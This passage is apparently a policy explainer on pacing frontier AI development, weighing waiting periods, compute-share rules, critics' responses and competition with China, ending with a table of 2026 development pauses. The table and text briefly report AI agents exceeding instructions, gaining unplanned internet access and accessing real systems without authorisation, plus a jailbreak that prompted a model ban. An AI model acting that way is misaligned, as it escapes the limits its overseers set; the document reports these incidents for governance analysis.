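| 10 points | 14 days | 52 days |
| 15 points | 14 days | 90 days |

The second row corresponds to the average pace since late 2024. In the last row, a surge at one company would lengthen the wait for every company. The authority would need scores for unreleased models because companies use these models for research before releasing them.

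A fixed wait is mildly countercyclical. A 14-day wait applies a fifth of the time if a developer finishes a frontier model every 70 days, and half the time if it finishes one every 28 days. But safety staff get only 14 days with each model, even when each is a much bigger step than the last.

Restrictions can also last until a developer meets a condition, as OpenAI's September pause did. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, favours this approach, arguing that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of imposing a fixed delay. Such restrictions respond to the state of the safeguards, whereas a countercyclical buffer could tighten before anyone had found a fault in them.

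The legally required waiting period Amodei proposes is partly adjustable, because an agency could lengthen it substantially. Bank regulators have similar discretion, but his proposal lacks the published indicator that guides them and lets outsiders see when they have failed to act.

### A compute rule that could work as a buffer

The AI Futures Project proposed a scheme closer to a real buffer in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for US regulation:

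| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for openly published safety research |
| Limit on the models used in AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago |
| Maximum level of risk | Outside assessors must put existential risk below 1% a month |

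The minimum shares would leave at most 5% of a company's computing power for other work, including research on new capabilities. Auditors inside the company would check the split. They wouldn't have to judge whether each project counted as safety research, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% set aside for safety research, so it would gain little by using that share to get ahead of rivals.

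The government would adjust the minimums according to measured capabilities, perhaps using Epoch's index. For example, a company with 100,000 chips could start with 5,000 for capability research. If the index rose too fast, the government might raise the customers' share from 70% to 73%, leaving 2,000 chips for that research. If progress slowed, it could lower the share to 65%, leaving 10,000. The rule is countercyclical and has a measurable unit, but Lifland and colleagues give no schedule for the adjustments.

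Amodei is open to limits on computing power for research but prefers a rule that blocks models without matching safeguards, because this rewards developers for making AI safer. The AI Futures Project agrees that a limit on risk would be the best system if it worked well, but considers the science of risk assessment too immature for such a rule today. Auditors can count chips more easily than they can estimate the chance of catastrophe.

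### Whether the steps are far too small

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the 60- to 90-day waits applied to every improvement from January 2027, they would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The estimated delays from a 14-day wait throughout the same period are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

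The six-week delay in pretraining looks larger but has less effect, only two or three days in Lifland's model, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can probably start with better methods. All these figures are medians of wide ranges and depend on the group's own model of how AI speeds up research.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by no more than 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during them. He compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop instead of slowing down slightly. He thinks a company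 that may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do.

Amodei replies that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and AI has great benefits. He believes powerful AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if the company came to believe otherwise. He also considers giving up six weeks a substantial sacrifice, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

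Anthropic's sacrifice is a poor measure of the benefit to everyone else. In Gan's model, restraining one of three labs reduced risk less than a third as much as restraining all three. Häggström can still point out that this is better than nothing, and a halt might persuade others to follow. But one company's example would have to be very persuasive to match the effect of a common rule.

Lifland sees some value in the 14-day trial as practice. Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, so the trial could show, for example, whether a developer can separate that work from capabilities research. A law with a longer wait would need the same distinction.

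### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies design their own regulation. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic and would not last if they threatened its business. His main example is the outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

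Pay is another problem. Karpf expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. But if the company's backers pay the evaluator a matching salary, the evaluator is no longer independent. Karpf likens this arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen auditing the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

Anthropic's terms address part of this. According to Vonk, evaluators may publish their findings, and Anthropic may remove sensitive details but may not remove a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. METR has published criticism of the company. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and writes their contracts, and it redacted key evidence from METR's assessment of its research pace.

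Karpf wrote before Amodei's November essay, which calls for mandatory testing and a government power to stop training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits. These terms would also bind Anthropic, which weakens the charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. But until a legislature adopts something like them, the companies still decide how fast to develop AI.

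Amodei wants governments to follow a defined procedure for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over its use even with such a procedure, because experts can't yet measure the risks well enough to settle them. One example is the June ban on Fable 5, when Anthropic and the White House disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was.

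### The fear of losing ground to China

In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that its supporters want to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead or less than half of a twelve-month one.

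Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers train some models on the outputs of American models, and could steal the models or the methods behind them. Less advanced American models would give them less to copy. This would limit how much of their lead American companies lose during a delay, but they would still lose some, because Chinese companies also make their own advances.

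Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including export controls on chips, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. The AI Futures Project doubts that a national slowdown would be enough, because it thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. It favors pausing AI research soon, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under its plan, if talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

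The US and China made a modest start in September, when Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers. Amodei also mentions a hotline for reporting incidents. An international buffer would require each government to verify that the other has slowed its AI training, which a hotline can't do.

### What the cases can show

| Restriction | Signal | Decided by | Length | Known cost | What outsiders could check |
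|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Hacking ability | Anthropic | Two months until a version with safeguards | Sales forgone, amount unpublished | Published evidence of the model's ability |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Jailbreak | White House, then Anthropic | At least four days | All customers lost access | The shutdown and the published technique |
| OpenAI training, summer | Hugging Face attack, Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Delayed research, 20% extra computing power for monitoring | An outside investigation of the attack |
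| Anthropic training, summer | Unauthorised access to real systems | Anthropic | Several weeks | Unpublished | Little until Anthropic disclosed it |
| OpenAI training, September | Agents exceeding instructions, unplanned internet access | OpenAI | About four weeks | Unpublished | Mainly OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic training and releases, November | None stated, but research threshold met | Anthropic | At least six weeks for training, open-ended for releases | Over 100 staff reassigned, some launches delayed | Evaluators inside the company |

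These cases show that restraint is feasible. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and resumed within a month, and Anthropic withdrew a model from all its customers at once. An AI authority would therefore not need to give developers the year's notice that banks get.

It is harder to tell whether the restrictions reduced harm. If OpenAI's agents cause fewer incidents in the coming months, the reason could be the offline environments, fewer risky experiments or less thorough reporting. No similar company had the same accidents and carried on unchanged, so there is nothing to compare against. Some benefits are still likely, because an agent without an internet connection has fewer ways to attack outside systems.

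The two companies were close rivals throughout the year, and simple race models predict that close rivals will cut safeguards. Their summer pauses show that competition doesn't always have this effect. One company may have paused because the other did, which would suggest that restraint spreads between competitors. But each had just suffered embarrassing accidents, so both may instead have been reacting to their own failures.

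Selective reporting may make developers' record of holding back look better than it is. Suppose developers receive 20 serious warnings in a year, pause after five and announce four of the pauses. If the other warnings stay private, outsiders see a pause after every warning they know about, although developers paused after only a quarter of all the warnings. Banking authorities avoid this problem by publishing their buffer rates even when they leave them at zero. AI developers could create a similar record by telling an auditor every three months which warnings they had received and what, if anything, they had done in response.

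Companies also have reasons to pause that have little to do with the danger. Gizmodo argued that calls for a slowdown make developers look like champions of safety without requiring much of them. Fudan University (2026) noted that Anthropic's June appeal for a slowdown came days after it reportedly filed to go public. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI's August pause was a legitimate effort, and that more of the company's researchers would have left without it.

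Mixed motives don't make a pause less useful, but they affect whether the next one will happen. A company that pauses to keep its staff or reassure investors may not pause when those groups are less worried, even if the risk is higher. For this reason, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. No completed training pause of known length lasted much more than a month, so these pauses are weak evidence of what a developer would do if holding back meant losing its place at the frontier.
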